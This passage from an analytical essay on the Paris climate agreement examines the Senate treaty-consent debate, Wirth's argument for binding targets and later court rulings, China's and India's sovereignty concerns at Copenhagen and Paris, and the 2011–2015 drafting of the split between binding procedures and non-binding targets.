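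Groves argued that all eight factors in the State Department's manual pointed to an Article II treaty. The Agreement would affect the whole economy, and the administration planned to meet its pledge partly through the Clean Power Plan, an EPA rule that required states to limit emissions from power plants. Congress would have to provide the money for climate finance. The Agreement had no end date, and it had taken years to negotiate, so the president could not claim he needed to act quickly. Obama had called it the best chance to save the planet. Groves thought an agreement with such large domestic effects needed a vote by elected representatives to be legitimate.

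He could also point to a resolution urging Obama to send the Agreement to the Senate, which had 33 Senate co-sponsors, one short of the 34 votes that can defeat a treaty when all senators vote. The will of Congress matters legally as well as politically, because the Supreme Court has treated a president's power as weakest when he acts against it. But Congress did not pass any of the resolutions on the subject. The older Byrd-Hagel Resolution was not binding, and it mainly opposed an agreement that exempted developing countries, which the Paris Agreement did not do.

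Some of Groves's other arguments assume a stricter agreement than the one governments adopted. He writes that the United States "is obligated" to undertake economy-wide emission targets, but Article 4.4 says only that developed countries "should" do so. He quotes Article 9.1 but omits the words that tie it to existing obligations. And the Clean Power Plan, which the EPA had issued under a domestic statute before the conference, would have applied to the states whether or not the president joined the Agreement.

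Groves is also wrong that US practice with environmental agreements was uniform. The Senate voted on many of them, including the treaties on endangered species and the ozone layer, but presidents accepted others on existing authority. The United States joined an air quality agreement with Canada this way in 1991, because the agreement's commitments tracked the Clean Air Act amendments that Congress had passed the year before. It later did the same with several protocols to a European treaty on air pollution.

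The most recent precedent was the Minamata Convention on Mercury, a 2013 global treaty with detailed rules on mercury in products and emissions. The administration joined it without a Senate vote, arguing that the United States could carry it out under existing law. Bodansky found no sign that anyone in Congress objected. Climate Home News reported that Stern cited the convention to the senators when they accused him of bypassing them.

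An agreement also doesn't need the Senate's consent just because it is important. The Center for American Progress (2015), a liberal think tank, argued that whether it needs consent depends on its content and context. Presidents have made very consequential agreements without it, including the Yalta Agreement of 1945 and the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973.

A witness at a Senate hearing in November 2015 was a more moderate critic than Groves. Writing in Opinio Juris' *A Treaty or Not a Treaty?* (2015), he argued that an agreement with legally binding emission cuts should go to the Senate as a treaty, and that senators should make the State Department identify which parts would be binding. The administration accepted the first point, and the final text largely met the second, because its drafters chose between "shall" and "should" clause by clause.

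Bodansky and Koh's approach gives the better account of the law as it stood in 2016. Almost all the binding duties on the United States were procedural or had a basis in the UNFCCC, and carrying them out did not require Congress to change the law. The critics' political argument was stronger. Bodansky himself thought that a vote in Congress would have shown broader support and made a later withdrawal less likely. But he noted that how the country joins an agreement makes no legal difference to withdrawal, since a president can in practice withdraw from one that the Senate approved.

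A court was unlikely to settle the argument. A federal appeals court had refused to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement needed the Senate's consent, because it considered this a political question. Private citizens would also have struggled to show that the Paris Agreement itself had injured them, as any harm would have come from domestic regulations. So the administration's own lawyers effectively decided how much the president could accept without the Senate, and they had good reason to stay well within that limit if they wanted to avoid a fight.

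### Could the president have accepted a binding target?

David Wirth, a Boston College law professor who had been responsible for international environmental issues in the State Department's legal office, thought the administration was more cautious than the law required. In *The International and Domestic Law of Climate Change*, Wirth (2015) argues that the president did not necessarily need a Senate vote even to accept a binding commitment to cut emissions. He developed the argument in two articles after the conference.

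He starts from the premise that a statute can support an executive agreement without mentioning one. If a law already allows the government to do what an agreement requires, the president can promise other countries that it will do so. His leading example is the Minamata Convention on mercury.

Wirth thought the Clean Air Act could do the same for greenhouse gases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007, the Supreme Court held that the Act covers them. The EPA then set standards for vehicles and later issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power-plant emissions to 32 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. Obama pledged to cut total US emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Wirth saw no legal need to make that pledge non-binding if the government could meet it with powers it already had. He regarded the 1992 assurance as a Senate committee's preference, with no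 legal force.

Bodansky thought that accepting a binding emission target without a Senate vote would go beyond past practice, mainly because a target is a different kind of commitment from the ones in earlier executive agreements. In the Minamata Convention, the United States promised to apply specific controls that its laws already provided for. An emission target would have limited emissions across the whole economy, and no US law set such a limit. The government could adopt every measure it had planned and still miss the target if the economy grew faster than expected or fuel prices changed.

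Wirth's own analysis partly supports this objection. He concedes there was "no obvious legal authority" for imposing a Kyoto-style target across all sectors. The administration had worked around this by adding up the cuts it expected from separate rules on cars, power plants and other sources.

It was also unclear whether those cuts would add up to the target. Wirth cites a study by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, that found existing powers sufficient, and another by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions that found a remaining gap. Senator James Inhofe, a Republican opponent of the administration's climate policy, quoted a former general counsel of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, who had calculated that the planned measures would deliver only about 68 to 75 per cent of what the pledge required. The administration never published its own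 calculation.

At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States offered to cut its emissions "in the range of 17%", a figure taken from a climate bill that had passed the House of Representatives. Biniaz helped draft the pledge before anyone knew whether the Senate would agree, so it referred to "anticipated" legislation. The Senate never passed the bill, but because the pledge was only political, the United States did not breach international law.

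Wirth was still right that the caution was partly a policy choice. Stern gave the senators two reasons for non-binding targets that would have applied even if the Clean Air Act had clearly supported the president's power to accept a binding one. He thought many countries would refuse binding targets, and that others would pledge less if they feared the consequences of falling short.

Wirth argued that this choice meant the pledge might not last. A later president who disliked a non-binding target "need only say 'I changed my mind'", and would break no international law. A binding target would have forced that president to withdraw formally or break a legal commitment. That protection would have been limited, since the Agreement allows withdrawal and Obama's successor withdrew.

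### How Wirth's argument has aged

Wirth wrote while the courts were still considering the Clean Power Plan, which the Supreme Court had suspended in February 2016. He expected the EPA to keep its power to regulate power plant emissions even if it lost the case, but he was only partly right.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Clean Air Act did not authorise the approach behind the Clean Power Plan. The EPA had set limits that assumed electricity companies would move production from coal to gas and renewables. The court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. It did not overturn *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and the agency could still require individual plants to run more cleanly, though this produces smaller cuts in emissions.

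Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The ruling made it riskier for a president to base an international promise on a new reading of an old statute.

In February 2026 the Trump administration's EPA repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the basis of federal climate regulation. It also repealed the vehicle standards that depended on the finding. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. Opponents challenged the repeal in court.

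Wirth's general rule still holds, because none of these decisions concerned the president's power to make international agreements. A president can still accept a binding duty that existing law allows the government to carry out. Wirth's view of the 1992 assurance also stands, since the assurance is no more binding now than it was then. So does his argument that the procedural duties in the Paris Agreement had a sound legal basis, because they rested mainly on the president's own powers and the UNFCCC. But the UNFCCC provides that basis only while the United States remains a party, and in January 2026 the White House announced that the country would leave.

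His claim that the Clean Air Act could support a binding target for the whole economy no longer holds. One of the main rules he relied on went beyond the EPA's powers, and the agency has since said it lacks much of the authority behind the others. A future administration could restore the 2009 finding, but it would still face the limits set in *West Virginia v. EPA*. It would probably need a new law for a target of the size Obama pledged.

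These events also make the caution of 2015 look more reasonable than Wirth allowed. If Obama had accepted a binding target, the United States would still have had to meet it after losing one of its main legal tools for doing so. Wirth answered this concern by noting that the Supreme Court set aside the EPA's mercury rule for power plants in 2015 without raising any apparent doubt that the country could comply with the Minamata Convention. But a government that loses a mercury rule can write another to apply the same controls, whereas a rule that was supposed to deliver a large share of the country's total emissions cuts is much harder to replace.

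## What were China and India protecting?

China and India opposed binding emission targets for themselves, for reasons that had little to do with the US Senate. Their resistance is often put down to sovereignty, a word that covers three separate concerns. Both governments wanted to choose their own targets, to limit how far outsiders could examine their policies, and to keep heavier duties on the countries that had grown rich first. The Paris Agreement lets them choose their targets. It subjects them to outside review but restricts how the reviewers may behave, and it distinguishes less sharply between rich and poor countries than they had asked.

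### Three concerns under one word

Each concern leads to a different kind of treaty. A government that mainly wants to choose its own target may accept strict reporting on that target. One that dislikes foreign reviewers may accept a negotiated target if it can check its own progress. One that cares most about fairness may want a binding treaty if it binds rich countries more tightly.

India based its position on fairness from the start. Mohan (2017), in *From Rio to Paris*, traces the argument to a 1972 speech in which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi accused developed countries of causing the world's environmental problems. In 1991 the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, argued that countries should divide the work of cutting emissions according to their emissions per person.

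Indian negotiators took up these ideas, and the UNFCCC included a related principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all states share responsibility for the problem, but how much each should do depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and what means it has.

Figures on emissions and income support India's case better than China's, although China was also far poorer than the United States. A study that Mohan cites attributes 20 per cent of the temperature rise by 2100 to US emissions between 1850 and 2012, 17 per cent to the European Union's, 12 per cent to China's and 5 per cent to India's. In 2015 output per person was about $1,600 in India, $8,000 in China and $56,000 in the United States.

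The two countries pressed the three concerns at different times.

| Concern | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own target | Refused even voluntary commitments in the Kyoto talks; announced its own goal in 2009 | Announced its own goal in 2009, and a date for peak emissions in 2014 |
| Limiting outside review | A red line for years; helped draft compromises in 2009 and 2010 | Resisted strongly in 2009; accepted review in general terms in 2015 |
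| Heavier duties for rich countries | A constant demand since before the UNFCCC | A central demand in its 2015 submission |

India began to change its position on targets at the Bali conference in 2007, when it accepted that developing countries should join the effort voluntarily. Two years later it offered to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 20 to 25 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Mohan sees this as part of a broader foreign policy in which India accepted more responsibility for global problems.

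### The quarrel at Copenhagen

The dispute over outside review reached its critical point on 18 December 2009, when Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Jairam Ramesh, then India's environment minister, did much of the arguing. In *Climate negotiations and India*, he recalls that the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had told him when he was appointed that May not to be "obstructionist".

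Obama named three obstacles to a deal: a global goal for cutting emissions by 2050, international checks on each country's actions, and a legally binding treaty. Ramesh objected that a global goal could close off development options for poorer countries. Once rich countries stated their share of a global total, the remainder would have become a limit on everyone else's emissions. Obama gave way, and the negotiators returned to an earlier statement that warming should not exceed 2°C.

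Obama insisted on international checks. Ramesh had already spent hours trying to agree on the wording with Michael Froman, a White House adviser, and He Yafei, a Chinese vice foreign minister, but they had failed. Ramesh and He Yafei had agreed, however, that their countries would reject any text without the phrase "while ensuring that national sovereignty is respected".

Obama sent the negotiators to a corner of the room to try again. Ramesh proposed "international discussion" and then "international consultations", and the Americans refused both because they wanted a reference to "assessment". Ramesh offered "analysis" instead, which his Brazilian counterpart narrowed to "technical analysis". After about ten minutes Ramesh told Obama that the four countries could accept consultations and technical analysis, but not scrutiny, review or assessment.

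Obama thought "consultations" sounded like a "pointless talk shop". Ramesh replied that the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization already held consultations with their members, and Obama accepted the precedent. Obama then objected that the word "technical" would limit what the analysis could cover, so the four countries dropped it. In return Ramesh asked for the reference to sovereignty, and Obama said "done".

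The *Copenhagen Accord* of 2009 therefore lets developing countries check most of their own actions at home and report the results every two years. It also provides for "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines "that will ensure that national sovereignty is respected".

The leaders spent much less time on the binding treaty. Singh said much more work was needed before anyone could commit to one, and Obama agreed.

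Stern, who was also there, says China made concessions at the meeting. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), a podcast interview, he says the Americans wanted developing countries to accept some international review of their reports. They also wanted each country to submit its commitments to the UN system rather than just announce them in a press release. He says China had never agreed to either demand before the meeting and had agreed to both by the end.

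Both versions are plausible. Ramesh's wording was softer than the Americans had wanted, but China did let outsiders examine its reports. Ramesh wrote his account at least seven years later and gives himself a large role in it, though he quotes two American authors, Strobe Talbott and Jeffrey Bader, who also describe him arguing with Obama.

Both accounts suggest that China was sensitive about review, though neither comes from the Chinese side. Ramesh recalls that Xie Zhenhua, the Chinese climate minister, banged the table and shouted about the compromise even though his premier, Wen Jiabao, supported it. Wen told the interpreter not to translate. Stern says many other developing countries had no objection to review. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported that China in particular was wary of intrusive international monitoring of its industry.

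Indian politicians worried about sovereignty too. The main opposition party attacked Ramesh for softening India's position, and he had to insist that the Accord did not compromise the country's sovereignty. According to Mohan, the dispute also split the delegation, and three senior negotiators who disagreed with Ramesh lost their places for part of 2010.

### How the language reached the Paris Agreement

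At Cancún in 2010, India put forward a proposal, prepared with China, Brazil and South Africa, that set more detailed rules for the consultations. The process would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Ramesh says the proposal broke the deadlock. The four countries also secured "international assessment and review" for developed countries, a phrase they had refused for themselves a year earlier. The UN climate regime now had two systems of review, and the one for developing countries was gentler.

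In June 2015, China still wanted separate reporting systems for developed and developing countries. In its pledge document, it asked for developed countries to report through the existing review systems, including the stricter Kyoto rules. Developing countries would report through their own existing arrangements, in a way that was "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respecting national sovereignty".

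That September, Xi and Obama agreed on wording that made a single system easier to accept. Their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) supported "reporting and review" in "an appropriate manner", with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". A developing country would therefore qualify for flexibility only if it lacked capacity. Article 13.2 of the Paris Agreement uses almost the same words as the statement.

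Article 13.3 requires states to implement the reporting system in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", and to avoid placing an undue burden on any party. India and its partners had written this language to protect developing countries, but in the Paris Agreement it covers every country. In exchange, China and India accepted a single system of expert review for all parties.

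The language limits what reviewers can do with their findings. Under the detailed rules that governments adopted at Katowice in 2018, expert teams may point out gaps in a country's reporting, but they may not make political judgments or assess whether its pledge is adequate. These limits protect a country's freedom to choose its target, as well as protecting it from intrusive review, because a reviewer who could call a target too low would have some influence over the next one.

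Article 15 applies the same approach to compliance. The compliance committee must be non-adversarial and non-punitive, and it must pay particular attention to each country's capabilities and circumstances. Developed countries wanted this too, not just China and India. They feared a repeat of Kyoto's enforcement branch, which had policed only their emissions.

### What the 2014 announcement settled

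By 2014 the United States and China both wanted to choose their own targets, and they made this position public together. Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their targets side by side when they met in Beijing that November. Stern doubted at first that China, given its ties to other developing countries, would want to be seen "walking down the aisle" with the United States. But the Chinese were open to it, and the two governments negotiated for about nine months without a leak.

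The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) states what each country "intends" to do. The American target became Obama's Paris pledge. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, to make best efforts to peak earlier, and to get around 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Neither government set the other's target or promised the other that it would meet its own.

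Outside influence did still have some effect on the targets. In the Georgetown interview, Stern says China and the United States each had to be comfortable with the other's proposed target, because neither president wanted to endorse a weak one. China therefore let another government look at its pledge before it was final, but it did so in private, with a single country of similar power, and it could question the American target in return.

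The announcement also gave negotiators new wording on fairness. The two presidents committed to reaching an agreement that reflected common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The Lima conference adopted this wording a month later, and Article 2.2 of the Paris Agreement repeats it with one small change.

The last six words allowed each side to keep its own view of the principle. Rajamani (2015) sets out two readings in *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*. Under the first, a country's responsibilities change as its circumstances do, so China would owe more as it grew richer. Under the second, the words add little, because a country's capabilities already depend on its circumstances. The first reading suited the United States, which wanted to end the permanent division of 1992, while the second was easier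 for China to defend to other developing countries.

The announcement did not settle the legal form of the new agreement. It repeated the vague wording that governments had agreed on in 2011, and it did not say how the pledges would be reviewed.

### What self-set targets allowed

China and India used their freedom under Paris to set targets that Kyoto would not have permitted. A Kyoto target limited a country's total emissions. China and India instead pledged to reduce emissions intensity, the amount emitted per unit of economic output. Total emissions can still rise under such a pledge, and would double if the economy grew fivefold while intensity fell by 60 per cent.

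The Chinese government pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 60 to 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030. That target alone would have let emissions rise above their 2005 level if the economy grew to more than about two and a half to three times its 2005 size. By 2014, China had already achieved a cut of 33.8 per cent, more than half of what it pledged. It also pledged that its emissions would peak around 2030, which was a firmer constraint on their growth, but it did not say how high the peak would be. It repeated the non-fossil energy goal from the joint announcement and added a goal for forests.

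India pledged to reduce its emissions intensity by 33 to 35 per cent over the same period and set no peak year. If its economy grew to more than about one and a half times its 2005 size, its emissions could rise above their 2005 level and it would still meet the goal. It also promised that 40 per cent of its electricity generating capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, and that new forests and tree cover would absorb an extra 2.5 to 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

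India made its electricity goal conditional on technology transfer and low-cost international finance, including money from the Green Climate Fund, the UN fund for climate projects in developing countries. If the money did not come, India could say that rich countries had failed to do their part. China did not make its own targets depend on outside finance, though it argued that developing countries should receive support. It also offered to set up a fund to help other developing countries, and in September 2015 it promised 20 billion yuan for this.

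Indian officials presented the pledge as a generous step by a country with little historical responsibility. *India's Intended Nationally Determined Contributions* (2018), a slide presentation by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, is subtitled "Towards Climate Justice" and traces a path from Kyoto's binding targets for rich countries to voluntary efforts by developing ones. Ramesh notes that the commitments were almost the same as those he had argued for at Copenhagen and Cancún, apart from a solar target five times as large. The party that made them in 2015 had attacked him for his stance while in opposition.

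### The red lines of the Like-Minded Developing Countries

In the Paris talks, China and India belonged to the Like-Minded Developing Countries (LMDC), a negotiating group that defended a strict division between developed and developing countries. *Climate Change Battles in Paris*, by Meenakshi Raman, describes the negotiations from a viewpoint close to the LMDC's. Raman was a legal adviser at Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia.

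On the night of 11 December 2015, the LMDC met the French officials who were preparing the final text and gave them a list of what it called "super-redlines":

- The Agreement had to enhance the implementation of the UNFCCC, in line with that treaty's principles and provisions.
- Equity and differentiated responsibilities had to shape every part of the text.
- Developed and developing countries had to have clearly different duties on emissions.
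- Developed countries had to commit to provide finance, technology and training, and none of the duty to provide finance could pass to developing countries.

The group told the French that its 30 members were home to more than half the world's population and 70 per cent of the world's poor. It wanted the conference to succeed, but only on terms that respected these demands.

All four demands were about fairness. Raman writes that developing countries generally wanted legally binding provisions, "especially on the developed countries", and the LMDC did not list opposition to binding law as a red line. Developing countries feared that the United States and its allies would use a new agreement to escape the duties they had accepted in 1992.

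This explains why the group fought over seemingly minor phrases. Developed countries wanted the new agreement to serve the *objective* of the UNFCCC, which is to limit greenhouse gases, while developing countries wanted it to enhance the *implementation* of the UNFCCC, which would bring in the whole treaty, including rich countries' duty to provide finance. China and the Umbrella Group, a bloc of developed countries that included the United States, settled on wording that mentions both, and Article 2 says the Agreement acts "in enhancing the implementation of the Convention, including its objective". Developed countries can read this as a plain description of what the Agreement does, while developing countries can read it as a link to everything in the UNFCCC.

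The two sides had a similar argument over equity. The LMDC and the African countries wanted the Agreement to say that states "shall" implement it on the basis of equity and differentiated responsibilities. Developed countries wanted it to say that the Agreement "reflects" those principles. Developing countries objected because that wording would have implied that whatever balance the negotiators struck in Paris was fair by definition. The final text says the Agreement "will be implemented to reflect" the principles, which creates an expectation about how states should act but leaves them free to argue about what fairness requires.

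Raman thinks the LMDC protected its red lines, though with some dilution, and says the French got the United States to accept the group's points. The group did well on finance, which remained a duty of developed countries alone. It did worse on emissions, where the distinction between rich and poor countries came to depend on the wording of Article 4.4, which changed on the last day.

It also lost some arguments over review. The LMDC had argued for separate reporting systems until the end of the conference. It had also opposed any process for reviewing pledges before countries finalised them, because it feared that developing countries would be pressed to make up for what rich ones failed to do. Governments nonetheless agreed to hold a dialogue in 2018 to inform the next round of pledges, which Raman counts as a victory for the European Union. But the main review, a "global stocktake" every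 five years, assesses only collective progress, so no country has to defend its own target there, and each decides how to respond.

### Would they have accepted binding targets if the United States had?

Nobody can test this directly, because the United States never offered a binding target in the Paris negotiations. The closest case is Kyoto, where the US government agreed to a binding target in 1997 and neither China nor India accepted one in return. But both countries were much poorer then, the Berlin Mandate had already exempted them, and the Byrd-Hagel Resolution gave them good reason to doubt that the United States would ever be bound.

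Stern says that at Copenhagen the developing countries would not accept legally binding commitments, and that the United States would not accept them unless those countries did. As a US negotiator, he had an obvious interest in putting their refusal first, and the Obama administration would have struggled to win Senate approval even if China had agreed to be bound. Ramesh lists the United States with China, India and Saudi Arabia among the main opponents of a binding agreement in 2010. Brazil and South Africa supported one by then, so not all large emerging economies were opposed.

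Ramesh came closest to offering a binding commitment on India's behalf. At Cancún in 2010, he added a last-minute sentence to his speech: "All nations must take on binding commitments in an appropriate legal form." Foreign leaders praised him, and critics at home accused him of selling out the country. He then told India's parliamentarians that a domestic law with emissions targets would count as an appropriate legal form, and that India was not accepting absolute cuts or a peak year. Many in Delhi still objected, and his successor took a harder line at Durban a year later. If India's most flexible minister would go no further than a domestic law, an American commitment would probably not have persuaded the government to accept an international target.

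China stated its position more directly in its 2015 submission. It called for "a legally binding agreement" under which developed countries "shall" take on absolute targets for their whole economies, and developing countries "shall" undertake "diversifying enhanced mitigation actions" with finance and technology from the developed ones. China could safely ask for a binding US target because it knew the Senate would block one. But the submission also shows that, alongside such a target, China was prepared to offer a duty to act with no fixed limit on its own emissions.

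China and India would therefore probably have refused Kyoto-style limits in 2015 whatever the United States did. An American target would have answered their complaint that the largest historical emitter was avoiding its responsibilities, but would not have changed their view that a cap threatened their development. They might have accepted a firmer duty to carry out their own policies. China had proposed that all parties "shall formulate and implement" measures to reduce or limit emissions, which is close to what Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement requires.

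Raman concludes that self-chosen pledges with weak compliance were "the only possibility", because many governments, including the United States, were not ready to accept binding targets. The evidence from India and China supports this conclusion. Removing the American constraint would probably have led to a treaty with binding targets only for rich countries, the kind the Senate had opposed in 1997.

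## How was the split written into the text between 2011 and 2015?

The split between binding procedures and non-binding targets developed over four years of drafting. In 2011 governments agreed on a mandate that left unclear whether a treaty was required. By early 2015 most negotiators assumed that it was, partly because they no longer expected a treaty to make each country's target binding. The European Union still wanted countries to be legally required to carry out their pledges, and its compromise with the United States became Article 4.2.

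### Three options at Durban

At the Durban conference in December 2011, the European Union was willing to accept a second round of Kyoto targets, which developing countries wanted, even if it was "almost alone". In return it wanted talks on a new legal agreement that would cover every country. Bodansky lists Norway, Switzerland, the small island states, the least developed countries and the United States on the EU's side, but American support was lukewarm. Werksman recalls that the United States wanted "an indeterminate something in between" a Kyoto-style treaty and a set of conference decisions. *Time-out*, an analysis by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that US delegates made it obvious they preferred a non-binding deal.

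The draft mandate offered two options, a protocol or another legal instrument, and both meant a treaty. India insisted on adding a third, a "legal outcome". The EU rejected the phrase because, as The Independent reported, it could have meant a decision with no force in international law.

The argument reached its peak in a session that began at 3 a.m. on 11 December, well past the conference's scheduled end. Jayanthi Natarajan, who had succeeded Ramesh as India's environment minister, asked how she could give "a blank cheque" and sign away the rights of 1.2 billion people. She had complained that the text did not mention equity or common but differentiated responsibilities. Grenada, speaking for the small island states, described the attitude as "let them develop and let us die". China supported India's right to develop, but in Down To Earth's excerpts it does not ask for the weaker wording.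 Brazil wanted a legally binding deal.

The conference president, the South African minister Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, gave the two sides ten minutes to talk in a corner of the hall. An unnamed witness told Third World Network, an organisation sympathetic to India's position, that India offered to drop "legal outcome" if the text mentioned equity and differentiated responsibilities. According to the witness, the EU was willing, but Todd Stern said the principles "will never fly" with the United States. If this single account is right, India would have accepted a mandate for a treaty in exchange for language on fairness.

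The negotiators replaced "legal outcome" with "agreed outcome with legal force", a phrase The Independent credits to Brazil's chief negotiator, Luiz Figueiredo Machado. The mandate, known as the Durban Platform, therefore called for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Governments were to adopt it in 2015 and put it into effect from 2020. When the session resumed, the Russian delegate said it was difficult to understand what had happened in the room and asked to see the text in writing, and the president then closed the meeting.

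Bodansky calls the wording "purposefully obscurantist". The EU and India could both accept it because "legal force" had no settled meaning. All 27 EU governments agreed that it meant legally binding, but India could argue that the force might come from domestic law, in which case a conference decision recording each country's national measures would be enough. Ramesh had made a similar argument about domestic law a year earlier. According to *Looking beyond Durban*, an Indian commentary on the conference, the phrase left room, "however marginally", for something other than a treaty.

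Under the same sentence, the outcome would be "applicable to all Parties", which met the US demand that China and India no longer be exempt. It would also be "under the Convention", which Down To Earth considered the most crucial phrase in the mandate because the UNFCCC divides countries by their contribution to the problem. Rajamani agrees that the phrase suggests the UNFCCC's principles apply to the new agreement. So India got an indirect reference to the fairness principle that Stern had refused to name.

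### From commitments to contributions

For the next three years, governments avoided the question of legal form but made more progress on what to call the pledges. The United States proposed that countries draft their own plans, or "contributions", and expected peer pressure to draw in more countries. According to SEJ's *U.S. Envoy Sees New Plan Energizing Global Climate Talks*, a Reuters report, the idea gained support at talks in Germany, although China said it wanted far more binding commitments from wealthy countries.

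At the Warsaw conference in 2013, governments had to decide whether to call their pledges "commitments", which many took to imply a legal obligation, or "contributions". They chose "contributions", Werksman says, "because it was devoid of meaning". They invited every country to submit an "intended nationally determined contribution" before Paris, and their decision stated that the word "contribution" did not prejudge the legal character of the pledges.

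Werksman thinks that, in practice, the choice made binding targets less likely and a binding agreement more likely. The connection is plausible, because governments that feared being held to a target had less reason to resist a treaty once it seemed unlikely to make them meet that target.

Kishan Kumarsingh of Trinidad and Tobago co-chaired the negotiations from July 2013 to December 2014. In his preface to Sharma's *Guide to the Paris Agreement* (2020), he writes that nationally determined contributions would not have become a reality if he and his fellow chair had not been bold enough to put forward a draft decision at Warsaw. The idea for these contributions came from the United States, but a text from neutral chairs was probably easier to accept than an American one. Even so, many delegates remembered how a few leaders had written the Copenhagen Accord in private, and they distrusted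 any text that governments had not written themselves. At a meeting in Bonn in March 2014, Kumarsingh felt obliged to ask whether any party did not trust the co-chairs, and nobody answered.

### New Zealand's proposal and the Yale speech

By early 2014 governments had begun to say what legal force they wanted the contributions to have. Third World Network reported that Nauru, speaking for the small island states, asked for a binding protocol with binding contributions. AILAC, a group of Latin American countries, also wanted contributions to be nationally determined and legally binding. New Zealand suggested separating the contributions from the treaty.

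Under its proposal, which IISD (2014) summarised that March, each country would set out its commitment in a national schedule "supplementary to, and outside of, the legally binding agreement". The agreement itself would contain the rules. Every country would report under a common system and have to raise its ambition over time. A standard template would make the pledges easier to compare, and later conference decisions could fill in the details. Countries could also opt out of some of the rules on emissions commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such general opt-out, but it includes all the other elements in some form.

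The United States had a similar idea. Rajamani notes that in a February 2014 submission it already envisaged an agreement with the closing articles of a treaty, in which only some elements would be internationally binding. New Zealand's schedules offered a simple way to separate those elements from the rest.

Stern endorsed the proposal in a speech at Yale University on 14 October 2014. He called it "the most interesting proposal on the table", according to Science Media Centre's *NZ climate proposal supported by US* (2014). Countries would be legally required to submit a schedule for reducing emissions, and there would be binding rules on accounting, reporting, review and regular updates. But the content of the schedule "would not be legally binding at an international level". As Wirth quotes him, Stern argued that the Durban mandate allowed this because it required the agreement to be binding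 in at least some respects without specifying which.

Grist's *Here's Obama's latest strategy for a global climate deal* records three reasons Stern gave for leaving the targets non-binding. Two of them, which he repeated to senators a year later, were that some major countries would refuse binding targets and that others would pledge less if targets were binding. His third reason was that the binding rules would do "most of what is needed in any event", since other countries could see what each government had pledged and whether it was carrying it out. This was a prediction about how governments respond to scrutiny, and the negotiators had little evidence to test it.

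Stern expected objections from people who wanted a fully binding agreement. "We would counsel against that kind of orthodoxy", he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama administration details climate deal wish list*. In an article circulated by Third World Network, one critic dismissed New Zealand's idea as "cute" but unhelpful.

Experts in New Zealand were more divided. David Frame, a climate researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that an effective deal needed participation, compliance and stringency. He thought the proposal would greatly help participation and prepare the way for better compliance. Ralph Sims, an energy researcher at Massey University, warned that voluntary targets were unlikely to add up to enough to keep warming below 2°C, and that nobody could be sure countries were meeting their targets without a common method for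 measuring emissions. The Paris Agreement dealt with his second concern more fully than his first, by requiring countries to report regularly and account for their pledges.

In 2014, a Climate One interviewer asked Stern whether China was on board for a legally binding treaty. He replied that he had been about to say yes "until you said legally binding treaty". He thought China was ready to be part of the new agreement.

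### A tacit agreement on a treaty

Governments could not put off the question of legal form much longer. The UNFCCC requires the text of a new protocol to reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that adopts it, and a treaty needs closing articles that a conference decision does not. Yet the draft from the Lima conference in December 2014 still had a footnote leaving its legal form open, and so did the longer text that negotiators produced in Geneva in February 2015.

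That same month, legal experts met informally at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland. Bodansky, who helped organise the meeting, recalls "an impressive degree of consensus" that only a treaty would satisfy the Durban mandate. Almost everyone there agreed that a conference decision would not be enough, because such decisions generally have no legal force under the UNFCCC. Participants at a second meeting, in Stockholm in May, reached similar conclusions.

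These meetings could not commit any government, and Bodansky's account relies on his own memory. But the drafts support him, since every version of the negotiating text included the closing articles of a treaty. Governments never formally decided the issue, and some technical doubts remained. In July 2015, IIED's *Options for the Legal Form of the Paris Outcome*, a paper to help the least developed countries in the negotiations, noted that the UNFCCC had rules for adopting a protocol but that the other two Durban options were still unclear.

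Rajamani gives three reasons why India and the United States became more willing to accept a binding instrument. Vulnerable countries had built political momentum behind the idea, self-set contributions had reassured governments worried about sovereignty, and negotiators had come to distinguish between the form of the agreement and the legal character of the pledges. The last two reasons concern the weaker treatment of targets, which suggests that the split made a treaty possible as well as limiting what it could do.

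### The quarrel over "treaty"

Most negotiators had already accepted a treaty before the public argument in November 2015. On 11 November the *Financial Times* reported in the headline of an interview with John Kerry that the Paris deal would not be a legally binding treaty, and the French objected. Werksman blames the headline, because Kerry had said there were "not going to be legally binding reduction targets like Kyoto", which referred to the targets and not the whole agreement.

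This is only partly fair to the newspaper, because Kerry had also said that the outcome would "definitely not be a treaty". But the State Department had already made his point about targets to Senator Corker three weeks earlier. Hollande's demand for a legally binding deal was compatible with that point if he meant the agreement as a whole. The two governments could therefore argue about the word "treaty" while accepting the same closing articles. They disagreed more seriously about what each country would have to do about its own pledge.

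### Achieve, implement or pursue

The European Union wanted wording that would let it describe the pledges as legally binding. Its governments had accepted binding limits under Kyoto, and they wanted their economic competitors to meet the same standard. The small island states needed an agreement they could trust, because their survival might depend on it. Both feared that the United States and the large emerging economies, which disliked legal obligations for different reasons, would negotiate a weak agreement between themselves.

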